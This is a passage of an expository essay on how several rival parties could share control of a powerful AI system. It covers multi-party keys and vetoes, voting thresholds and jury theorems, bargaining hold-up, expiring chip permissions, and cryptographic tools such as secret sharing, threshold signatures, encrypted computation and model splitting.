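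Critch and Krueger consider rivals who each have their own system, unlike A to E, who share one. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology, so it offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. In the simplest version, a program runs only after several users have entered their passwords. The institutes could also split a system physically and each keep some of the parts.

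Such an exchange might make them less inclined to race. Developers hurry partly because whoever finishes first decides how the technology is first used, and Alpha has less to fear from finishing second if it holds a key to Beta's system. The exchange might also limit risks that only one side wants to take. Alpha might accept some chance of a global disaster to advance a political cause. Beta would suffer in the disaster and may not care about the cause, so it has good reason to refuse.

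This works less well when both institutes are tempted to take the same risk, for instance because both are running out of money. They could also use their keys for commercial gain. Alpha might delay a product that competes with its own, or the two might agree to hold back cheap products from everyone. Critch and Krueger recognise that key holders could collude and that it is difficult to share control within antitrust law. They also point out that holders who often doubt whether a system is working may stop it so frequently that it is no longer worth sharing.

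Reciprocal control is a proposed direction for research, and it would need other safeguards. Alpha's key covers only the systems that Beta has declared, so it wouldn't help if Beta had a secret data centre.

### Votes and vetoes over large computations

Sastry and colleagues would attach the keys to the chips. Several parties would share control of a "start switch" for very large computations through digital votes and vetoes. In the version they describe, the chips begin work only when every party has cryptographically signed the job. The lock could cover the riskiest uses of finished models as well as the riskiest training runs.

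They suggest that government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys. They compare the idea to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one authorised person to open.

They acknowledge that a shared switch makes it harder for one developer to endanger everybody, but also gives enormous power to each party that can block a technical advance. They note that well-meant efforts to let many groups veto decisions have blocked good projects, including some that would have served the aims behind the vetoes. If A to E all had to sign every large run, E could hold up B's work over an unrelated quarrel.

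Another problem is that E has to know something about B's training run to judge it, and the details most useful for judging it may also be the most useful to a competitor. A leak could help rivals catch up and intensify the race. But if B keeps everything secret, E has no basis for deciding whether to sign.

Sastry and colleagues hope that zero-knowledge proofs might help. With these cryptographic methods, B could convince E that a claim about the run is true without revealing anything more. For example, B might prove that the run stays below an agreed size. But such proofs work only for claims that people can state exactly, and nobody can yet state "this system will be safe" in that way.

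The paper's many authors disagree about which of its proposals would be desirable. They call this one speculative and think perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it.

### Nine founders and a two-thirds lock

The most detailed scheme is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". The original Intelsat was an intergovernmental consortium that built a global network of communications satellites and gave each country votes roughly in proportion to its investment. MacAskill gives specifics so that people can criticise them, and expects many to be wrong.

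Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 computing operations to train a model. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

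The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are mainly in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has built AGI.

Decrypting the weights takes two thirds of the nine founders, so any six can do it and any four can prevent it. The United States counts the same as New Zealand. It needs five partners to decrypt the weights, and six of its eight partners could decrypt them without it. If each founder can use its kill switch alone, a single founder can stop the system, even though starting it takes six. That fits the argument that stopping should be easy, but it would also let any of the nine governments threaten the others with a shutdown once their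 economies depended on the system.

Votes on the project's decisions instead follow ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that have agreed not to train frontier models. Later members, including companies and individuals, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

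With 52% of the votes, the United States wins any ordinary vote by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to set on its aims, need two thirds. The United States can block these because it has more than a third of the votes, but it is 14.7 percentage points short of passing them alone. If only other founders supported it, it would need practically all eight of them. If those eight hold equal shares of just under 1.9% each, the nine founders together have 67%, and losing one partner brings them down to about 65%.

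All this assumes that every share carries a vote. Shares that belong to companies don't, and if the founders count only voting shares, the American portion grows:

| Which equity votes | Voting equity, as % of the whole | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% |
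| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States could win major votes alone if 22% of the equity had no vote, because its 52% would then be two thirds of the remaining 78%. That could happen if companies bought nearly all of the 23%, or on the first day, before anyone had bought any of it. If the countries in good standing had no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12%.

MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the *votes* in his summary, so he may intend to fix its voting share whatever the others buy. He also includes a safeguard that two thirds of the founders must agree to any major decision, so the United States would still need five partners even if it had 77.6% of the votes.

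But the draft treaty leaves out this rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share. If only voting shares count, the United States might be able to decide alone when to deploy a model. It might even be able to amend the treaty, since an amendment is also a major decision. It still couldn't decrypt the weights without five partners, because winning a vote wouldn't give it the other pieces of the key. It could try to train a new model on the computers in its own territory, and the partners would then have to rely on their kill switches.

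China could join and buy shares, but as a non-founding member it would hold no piece of the key. Countries outside the project that kept training frontier models would lose AI-related trade with it, but it is uncertain whether that would stop them. The original Intelsat faced a rival, Intersputnik, which the Soviet Union set up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Intelsat later competed with domestic and regional satellite systems and then with fibre-optic cables, until its privatisation in 2001.

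### Shares in place of keys

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying mainly on ownership and law. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Even a rival such as China could invest, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The government of the host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could forbid them to release an unsafe product.

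Bostrom argues for this partly on practical grounds. Companies are already developing AI and many have foreign investors, whereas a treaty organisation could take years to set up. Property law is also old and well tested. If politicians and wealthy people in many countries own part of an AGI company, they have a personal reason to resist anyone who tries to seize it.

A share is much weaker than a key. If D owns 15% of the company and thinks its new system is dangerous, D can vote against the launch and still lose. D's 15% of the shares might not even carry 15% of the votes. Bostrom suggests that there could be several classes of share. In his illustrative figures, a class A share has one vote and a class C share has 1,000. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, the class C owners would have 91% of the votes.

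The host government would hold something closer to a real key, since it could stop a training run or a release by law. This may be enough for parties who live under that government and trust it. But if A, B and C are American and D and E are Chinese, D and E would have to trust American courts to protect them from the American government when that government would have the most to gain from taking over the company. To reduce this danger, Bostrom suggests that the United States could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company, and that the company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad.

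Bostrom also allows for keys as an optional extra. Several foreign countries could each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. In his example, no country could halt the data centres alone, but any two thirds of the countries could do so until they were satisfied that the company's investors had their contractual rights. With nine countries, messages from four would keep the data centres running, and six would have to stop sending messages to halt them. Under MacAskill's plan, six of nine must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, so four can block decryption. Bostrom's numbers are the other way round because his keys protect investors from expropriation, and he doesn't want a few governments to be able to thwart the project.

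## Choosing how many keys must turn

Once A to E know which actions to lock, they have to decide how many of the five must agree to each one, balancing the risk of starting an unsafe system against the risk of leaving a safe one off.

### Two ways to be wrong

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied a committee that accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve. The members all want the same thing, but they judge imperfectly and report only a yes or a no. If each member approves independently with probability p, the committee accepts with probability

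P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), with j running from k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. For example, there are ten ways for exactly three of five members to approve, each with probability p^3 × (1 − p)^2.

Two values of p give the two error rates. Suppose, as before, that each of A to E approves an unsafe system with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.9:

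| Keys required | Unsafe system started | Safe system started | Safe system left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% | 41.0% |

Requiring a third key seems worthwhile, since it removes most of the remaining danger and prevents less than 1% of the safe launches. Requiring a fourth cuts the risk of a wrongful launch by a factor of almost 19, but A to E then fail to launch one safe system in twelve, and with a fifth they fail to launch two in five.

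### How the best number depends on the stakes

Whether a fourth key is worth requiring depends on how much worse a wrongful start is than a missed one. Sah and Stiglitz derive the best k from this comparison. With the figures above, a holder is nine times as likely to approve a safe system as an unsafe one, so each approval multiplies the odds of safety by nine and each refusal divides them by nine. Three approvals and two refusals leave one net approval, which multiplies the odds by 9. Four approvals and one refusal multiply them by 9^3, or 729, and five approvals multiply them by 9^5, or 59,049.

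A to E should start the system only if this factor exceeds a ratio R. To find R, they multiply the share of proposed systems that are unsafe by the harm from starting one, then divide by the product of the share that are safe and the benefit lost by not starting one. They should require three keys if R is between 1/9 and 9, four if it is between 9 and 729, and five if it is between 729 and 59,049.

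If half the systems are safe and a wrongful start is 100 times as bad as a missed one, R is 100 and A to E should require four keys. If nine systems in ten are safe, R drops to about 11, and they should still require four. But someone who thinks a wrongful start might end human civilisation could put R in the millions, and then even five approvals would not justify starting.

Better tests would help such a person more than a stricter rule. If each holder's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, unanimous approval would shift the odds by a factor of about 9.5 billion, though that number shouldn't be taken literally because it assumes that the five never share a mistake. Better tests can also justify fewer keys. With R at 50, A to E need four keys if they each err 10% of the time and three if they each err 1%. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that when the two kinds of error are equally likely,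 the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the judges improve.

Adding holders can reduce both kinds of error. If R is 100, A to E need at least three more approvals than refusals, so four of the five must approve. With nine holders, six approvals and three refusals give the same margin, and six of nine is the two-thirds threshold that MacAskill proposes for decrypting the weights. Requiring six of nine would wrongly start 0.006% of unsafe systems and fail to start 0.8% of safe ones. Both rates are much lower than with four of five.

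However, every extra holder also has to examine the system, which costs money. Under a unanimity rule, A to E could save some of that money by going in order, so that B examines only what A has approved, and so on. Rejecting an unsafe system would then take 1.1 examinations on average, compared with five for a committee. A safe system would need about 4.1. Going in order would therefore cost less than using a committee, but it would take longer because the examinations happen one after another.

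Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, call an organisation of this kind a hierarchy. Its opposite is a polyarchy, where a project goes ahead if any one decision maker accepts it, as when an inventor turned down by one firm tries the next. With two judges as accurate as A and B, a polyarchy accepts 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones, while a hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones. The polyarchy does better when most projects are good or when bad ones do little harm. Most new products generally fit this description, so people can want many keys on an AI system without wanting them on ordinary products.

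### When the holders make the same mistake

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that many judges can be better than one. If voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

But independence is hard to achieve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their votes independent, because the same evidence, methods and concepts may have shaped all of them. A more realistic theorem allows for evidence that sometimes misleads everybody. Under it, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points to the right answer.

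Suppose that A, B and C are firms in one country, whose government tells them how to vote, so they always vote together. Under a three-key rule, the system starts whenever they approve, whatever D and E think. If the government is as accurate as any single holder, it will wrongly start 10% of unsafe systems, the same share as one holder deciding alone. Requiring four keys means that D or E must also approve, which lowers the rate to 1.9%, but that is still about 40 times the rate for five independent holders under the same rule.

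Holders can lose most of their independence without any such order. If B, C, D and E each copy A's verdict half the time, perhaps because A has the best laboratory, and otherwise judge alone, the holders will start 7.6% of unsafe systems under a three-key rule. That is not much better than leaving the decision to A.

So A to E should choose holders who judge well, use different tests and answer to different superiors. Three holders who each err 10% of the time will reach a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. Adding two newcomers who err 40% of the time raises that to 5.7%. A government with no AI experts may have a good claim to a key because the system could harm its people, but giving it one would not improve judgements of safety until it hired competent evaluators.

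When the five meet to share their evidence, each judges from more sources, but they all come to rely on the same ones. They could perhaps get some of the benefits of both shared evidence and independent judgment if each ran its own test and recorded a verdict before meeting.

A to E should also be suspicious if they never disagree. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper about courts whose judges someone may have captured, points out that a captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when its verdict is unanimous. Under the rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. A to E need not go that far, but if all five approve ten systems in a row, they ought to ask whether any of them is copying the others. Even if every system were safe, five independent judges who each had a 10% error rate would approve all ten only 0.5% of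 the time.

### Voting against one's own evidence

All these figures assume that holders vote according to what they see. Under a five-key rule, E's vote matters only if the other four have approved, since otherwise the system stays off. E may therefore reason that four good results outweigh its own bad one, and approve. If every holder reasons this way, their approvals are little evidence of what they saw.

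*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries on this reasoning. It shows that a unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. If half the systems are safe and both mistakes are equally bad, a model of this type predicts that each holder from A to E will approve about half the time after a bad test result. Under unanimity, the five would then start 5% of unsafe systems and reject 23% of safe ones, whereas honest voting under a three-key rule would keep both rates below 1%.

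This seems less worrying when a wrongful start is by far the worse mistake, because E then has less reason to overrule its own test. If a wrongful start is 100 times as bad, then in the same model, A to E start about 0.012% of unsafe systems. That is more than the 0.001% in the table but still less than under a four-key rule.

Jurors can also talk, and a hung jury can lead to a new trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each of these features to the model and finds conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. A to E could copy the retrial by starting a system only if all five approve, abandoning it only if all five refuse, and running fresh tests after any split. If every round brought independent evidence, they would need 1.7 rounds on average and reach the wrong answer about once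 in 59,000 decisions. Few real tests are that independent, but a split vote does much less harm if it leads to another test instead of a final refusal.

### Selling one's consent

Rivals may also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the system would earn $50 billion for the five parties to divide, and all five keys must turn. E thinks the system is safe but won't turn its key for less than $20 billion. The others would rather pay than get nothing, so E has a good chance of succeeding. This is called hold-up, and every holder with a veto can try it.

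If several parties try it at once, they may deadlock. Each of the five might promise its voters or shareholders to reject anything below $15 billion. The promises add up to $75 billion, and the system stays off even though all five believe it is safe. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) analyses negotiators who announce such minimum demands and may be unable to back down later. It finds that under unanimity a wasteful outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if the announcements are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

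Under a four-key rule, E has less bargaining power because the other four can launch without it and share the money. D and E could still block a launch together and make a joint demand, but each would have to worry that the other might accept a private offer. All five could also agree on the division of profits before they know any test results. That would leave less to bargain over on launch day, though E might still ask for something else.

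A veto lets E demand $20 billion, but it also protects E from ending up with nothing. Under a three-key rule, A, B and C can start a system that makes money for themselves and puts most of the risk on D and E. D and E can foresee this, and may refuse to join unless they can block it.

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, give a more general reason for vetoes. They model sovereign countries that nobody can force to obey a vote, so any voting system has to rely on the members' willingness to accept the result. In the model, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, which may explain why so many international organisations use it.

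A lock only weakens this argument. The system won't run without enough keys, so the lock can enforce a refusal, but it can't make an outvoted member keep supplying engineers and electricity, or stay in the project at all. Weak parties therefore have good reason to insist on a veto over the decisions that could hurt them most, and the others have good reason to limit the number of decisions it covers.

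### Permissions that expire, and what happens when they do

In *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine several ways to ease the conflict between allowing vetoes and avoiding deadlock. They imagine that every advanced AI chip carries a second processor, which enforces rules about what the chip may compute. A group of major states or blocs, the approvers, can change these rules by signing an update. In the basic design, all approvers must sign new rules, which expire after a set period, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on the next set, a majority of them can extend the current one.

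The consensus requirement is meant to prevent abuse. No government can write rules that suit its own politics, because another will refuse to sign. But agreement is slow, and new restrictions have to satisfy whichever approver is most willing to take risks. A larger group is likely to be slower, and also laxer because it probably includes a bolder member. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of small states could act as one approver, to give them a say without adding many vetoes.

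E's veto over a launch keeps the system off, but an approver's veto over a new restriction leaves the chips running under the old rules, which may allow something dangerous. A designer therefore needs to know what will happen if the approvers don't agree before deciding how many approvals to require.

Supermajority voting prevents one approver from blocking a needed restriction, but it lets the others act together against one member. They could slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, or press a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules alone, which would give those states a veto again. States might accept the risk of being outvoted if they didn't know who would be targeted, and if they feared one member's growing power more than they feared the majority.

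Expiry makes sure that everyone adopts the latest rules. Without it, a state could quietly put off installing an update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while it alone could do what the update forbids. But if the approvers can't agree on new rules before the old ones expire, all the chips shut down, so an approver can demand almost anything for its signature. In the worst case, a state that has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips refuses to sign, and every other country's chips stop while its own keep running.

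Extensions remove most of that power, but they create a new way to cheat. If one approver can extend the old rules alone, it might sign a strict update in public and a secret extension for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder. But with only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two can refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Chips could also prove remotely which rules they are running, but a government could claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the approvers' signing keys might number every signature and block any that conflicts with an earlier one, but they leave the details to further research.

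Another approach is to make expiry less drastic by having chips fall back on a baseline ruleset, a permanent and fairly strict set of rules that always allows small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later update could forbid those computations. An outvoted state would still have working computers, so supermajority voting would be easier to accept. But early versions of the technology probably couldn't support such a fallback, and a major state would still be unlikely to accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

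They also consider ratchets, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Users then don't have to fear that a future majority will impose abusive restrictions. But nobody can tighten the rules when a new danger appears, or force users to repair a flaw in the original software. A ratchet makes most sense if the rules start very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and the approvers relax them as they learn which uses are safe. Even then, better algorithms may eventually make dangerous work possible with computations small enough to be legal.

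A to E could borrow from these ideas by making their permission to run the system lapse every three months unless four of them renewed it. Any two of them could then stop the system by doing nothing, so letting everything lapse together would be unwise once hospitals depended on it. Aarne and Petrie separate research from deployment, so that a veto might halt research while deployment continued under baseline rules. The hospitals would then keep their existing service while the five argued about training a successor.

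### Lost keys and new holders

A key can also be lost, and even experts have failed to plan for this. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, held an online election and divided the key to the results among three trustees. All three had to take part, so that no two could conspire to read individual votes or decide the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that nobody could then decrypt the results, and the association had to annul the election. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had evidently thought collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out.

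For the new election the association chose a 2-of-3 rule. It also promised clearer written procedures and replaced Yung, who had resigned, with Michel Abdalla, according to Turner. The new rule tolerates one lost key, but it lets two trustees conspire, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested three of five, which resists a conspiracy of two and tolerates two lost keys. If each trustee had an independent 2% chance of losing a key, the results would become unreadable 5.9% of the time under the original rule, 0.12% under two of three and 0.008% under three of five.

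A lost key works like a permanent refusal. If E loses its key under a four-key rule, A, B, C and D must all agree, and the chance of starting a safe system falls from 92% to 66%. If a thief takes E's key instead, it works like a permanent approval, so only three of the other four need to agree. At least three will wrongly do so for 0.37% of unsafe systems, about eight times the rate when no key is stolen.

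They will therefore need a way to replace keys and the people who hold them, and this can undermine the arrangement. If starting the system takes four keys but replacing a holder takes only three votes, A, B and C can dismiss D, appoint a friend and start the system with the friend's key. Replacing a holder against its will should be at least as hard as starting the system. But if the rule requires everyone's consent, including D's, then D can keep its key even after being caught selling it. A reasonable compromise is to let four of the five holders replace the fifth, with a waiting period during which the system can't start.

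In Aarne and Petrie's design, the manufacturer would set the approvers' public keys in each chip during assembly. That would make it hard for a majority to expel an approver it disliked. It would probably also make it hard to replace an approver that had lost its signing key, or a bloc that had split up, and the chips might outlast the alliance that agreed to control them.

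## Building a lock that no holder can open alone

Suppose A to E have chosen a 3-of-5 rule for starting their system. The computers are in A's building, and A pays the engineers who maintain them. A could break a written rule and start the system alone, so the other four want a lock that prevents this.

Cryptographers have known for decades how to divide a key among five parties so that at least three of them must agree to use it. It is much harder to keep control of the system after three have agreed to run it once.

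### Dividing a secret

The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, so A to E would encrypt them with a short key and then divide the key. Secret sharing divides a secret into pieces so that only a sufficient number of them reveals it. Shamir's version uses the fact that two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve.

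Say the secret is 7 and the curve is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2, where the 3 and the 2 are random numbers. The calculation is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17:

| Holder | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 + 3x + 2x^2 | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |
| Share (remainder) | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

C and D happen to have the same share, which does no harm because their values of x differ.

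Any three holders can recover the secret by multiplying each of their shares by a multiplier and adding the results. The multiplier for the holder at x = i is the product of j/(j − i) for the other two holders' positions j. For A, B and C, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7. For B, D and E, the multipliers are 10/3, −5 and 8/3, and the sum is again 24.

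If only A and B cooperate, they can work out that the secret is 7 plus C's share, modulo 17. But C's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too. A and B know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. The method is the same for a real key, but the prime needs to have about 78 digits.

The basic scheme doesn't protect A to E against a holder who lies. Suppose C hands in 1 instead of 0. A, B and C then calculate 8, which opens nothing. C knows that its lie added 1, so only C can work out that the secret is 7. Practical versions therefore let the holders check one another's shares before using them.

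The holders can also make a stolen share useless. If a thief copies E's share, the holders add a second random curve that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x + x^2. Their shares change to 0, 16, 4, 15 and 15, but the secret is still 7. The thief's old share no longer fits the new ones. Every holder has to destroy their old share, because any three old shares still reveal the secret.

### Keys that nobody ever holds whole

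Whoever draws the curve knows the secret, so if A draws it, A can start the system alone from the first day. The other four cannot find out whether A kept a copy.

The parties can do without this trusted dealer if each draws its own curve. Suppose the five curves start at 3, 9, 14, 1 and 14. Each party sends every other party the point on its curve at that party's position, then adds up the five values at its own position. These sums lie on a new curve, which starts at 3 + 9 + 14 + 1 + 14 = 41, or 7 modulo 17. Nobody has seen the 7, and it would take three holders to work it out.

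If three holders combine their shares on A's computer to use the key, A can copy the key and later use it alone. A threshold signature avoids this. An ordinary digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, enough holders can produce a valid signature together without rebuilding the secret key.

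The method is easiest to see in Schnorr signatures, where the signature is s = r + c × x. Here x is the secret key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a number that depends on the message. Take x = 7 and c = 5, and let A, B and C contribute 4, 6 and 9 towards r. Each holder multiplies its share by its multiplier and by c, then adds its part of r:

- A sends 4 + 5 × 3 × 12, which leaves 14.
- B sends 6 − 5 × 3 × 4, which also leaves 14.
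- C sends 9 + 5 × 1 × 0, which is 9.

The total is 37, or 3 modulo 17. Someone who knew the whole key would get the same answer, since r is 19 and 19 + 5 × 7 = 54, which is also 3 modulo 17. The random numbers hide the shares. Real protocols need further steps, such as stopping C from choosing its random number after seeing everyone else's.

A to E could design their machines to run the system only on a signed order. The order could name the exact program and an end date, so D couldn't get consent for one program and then run another.

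Companies such as Fireblocks and BitGo already use threshold signatures to guard cryptocurrency (Porechna, 2026, *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*). But some threshold schemes still need a trusted dealer, and moving to signatures that should withstand quantum computers creates new difficulties. The United States has standardised two such methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for ordinary signing. Researchers have designed threshold protocols for ML-DSA, but Porechna found no complete one for SLH-DSA that works without a dealer.

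A to E control the design of their machines, so they may not need a threshold signature. The machines could instead check signatures against five ordinary public keys, one for each party, and wait for three valid signatures. Each party could then change its own signing method without rebuilding the arrangement, and the record would show who had agreed. Threshold signatures are most useful when the receiving machine accepts only one signature, as in some cryptocurrency systems.

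### The copy that A keeps

Split keys protect weights only in storage. Once three parties have agreed to a run and A's machines have decrypted the weights, A can keep a copy. Any lock on the weights has this weakness. Requiring signatures has a similar one, because it controls only machines that check for them. If A can move the weights to a computer that doesn't check for signatures, A no longer needs the others to sign.

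To keep control for longer, B through E have to hide the weights from A even while the system runs, or make sure A can't tamper with the machines that run it.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A could run the system on encrypted weights and get an encrypted answer, which three of the five parties would have to decrypt together. The parties would therefore have a say over every answer instead of just the first launch.

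Secure multiparty computation does something similar with numbers split into shares. Suppose one weight is 7, and A and B each hold a share of 12. The shares add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3 and gets 36, which is 2 modulo 17. Their results add up to 4, which is the correct answer because 7 × 3 = 21, and 21 is 4 modulo 17. Neither party has learned the weight. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and the parties have to exchange messages to do it. A large model needs an enormous number of multiplications, as well as other operations that are even harder to do on shares.

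Both methods are slow. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported a computational overhead for each multiplication of more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation. It concluded that neither could be used to train large neural networks.

More recent systems can handle language models, but they are still slow. *EncFormer* (2026) combines the two methods and is roughly 30,000 times slower than ordinary computation. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, normally takes 4.5 milliseconds on one A100 chip, so at that rate it would need more than two minutes. *TurboFHE* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption alone and runs the same model in 8.1 seconds on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards. That is about 1,800 times as long as the ordinary run on one A100, though the comparison is rough because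 the hardware differs.

*Federated Inference* (2026) found that multiparty computation made small models run 50 to 200 times slower. The test ran on one machine and left out network delays, so parties in different countries would wait longer.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a considerably larger model, with eight billion weights, on a single H100 chip. They wanted to hide a customer's question from the company that runs the model, so the company can still read the weights. A to E need to hide the weights as well, which generally takes more computation because the computer has to multiply one encrypted number by another.

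Some of these systems also assume better behaviour than rivals can expect from one another. *FuseFSS* (2026) divides the work between two servers and takes about a quarter less time than the earlier system Sigma on one language model. But its security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages. A to E would also need protection against a party that sends false messages, and that protection usually slows the computation.

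Even a 50-fold slowdown would stretch a three-month training run to more than 12 years. Encrypted computation might suit A to E for a short, valuable task, such as an agreed safety test on a small model. It doesn't look practical for building a frontier system or serving millions of users.

It also wouldn't protect them from a dishonest majority. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three parties can reconstruct the hidden weights and run the system without the other two from then on. A party that never sees the weights may still collect enough of the system's answers to train an imitation.

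### Splitting the model itself

Because encrypted computation was so slow, Martic and colleagues looked at a method that needed less computation. A neural network processes information in layers, each passing its results to the next. The researchers proposed giving different layers to different parties, so that nobody would have the whole model.

In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. A training step works as follows:

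1. Alice runs the data through her layer.
2. She sends the results, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, measures the error and works backwards to find out how his weights should change.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which are the corresponding corrections for her part.
5. Alice finishes the calculation and updates her layer.

Neither Alice nor Bob can train or run the model without the other, and the method adds little computation. But Bob might train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They assume Bob has everything except Alice's weights, including all the training data or a simulator of the environment.

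They measure how hard the problem is by comparing the cost of repairing the model with the cost of training it:

MC-hardness(α) measures the cost of retraining to level α as a fraction of the original cost of reaching that level. It is the expected value of this fraction under whichever available retraining method makes that expected value lowest.

Here α = 1 is the original model's best performance, and α = 0.5 is halfway between an untrained model and that best performance. A hardness of 1 means Bob gains nothing over starting from scratch, and a hardness near 0 means Alice's layer gives her almost no protection.

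The researchers trained several models, erased one part at a time and retrained. AlexNet and ResNet50 recognised photographs from the ImageNet collection. A3C and Rainbow learned to play Atari video games, and IMPALA learned tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. For each erased part, the table uses the median result of the fastest retraining method tried:

| Model | Cost of full recovery | Cost of halfway recovery |
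|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, with the old model's stored experience | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| Rainbow, without it | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 28–62% |

The last column gives the cost of retraining as a percentage of the original cost of getting halfway, which is less than the cost of the whole training run.

The size of the missing part mattered surprisingly little. A3C's first layer has less than 1% of its weights, but replacing it took 66% of the original training, while replacing a layer with 93% of the weights took 33%. The game-playing models were generally harder to repair, perhaps because a damaged model can't play the good games it needs to learn from. Rainbow's results fit this explanation, since it needed much less retraining when it had a store of the original model's games.

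This is a weak guarantee for Alice. If training cost $1 billion, Bob might have to spend $400 million to cut her out, and he might well pay that for sole control. He could pay much less if he accepted a slightly worse model. ResNet50 regained 90% of its improvement for 2% to 15% of what that much improvement had originally cost. These figures are only upper limits, because the researchers tried just a few retraining methods and think much faster ones probably exist. An attacker might also have recorded earlier activations or inserted its own training data.

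The guarantee would be weaker still under a 3-of-5 rule. If A to E each took one-fifth of the layers, all five would have to take part to run the model. To let any three run it, the five could divide it into ten parts and give each party six, just as they would hand out the keys to ten ordinary locks. Any two parties would then lack only one of the ten parts, and they might be able to replace it by retraining.

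Since 2018, researchers have extended encrypted computation from small image models to language models, but the newer systems described here run finished models and don't train them. Other researchers have divided models between two kinds of hardware instead of between two owners. *SecureInfer* (2025) runs the most sensitive parts of a language model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and runs the rest on an ordinary graphics chip. This takes about 2.06 times as long as using the graphics chip alone, which is far faster than encrypted computation, but its security depends on A being unable to break into the protected hardware.

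### Guarding the room

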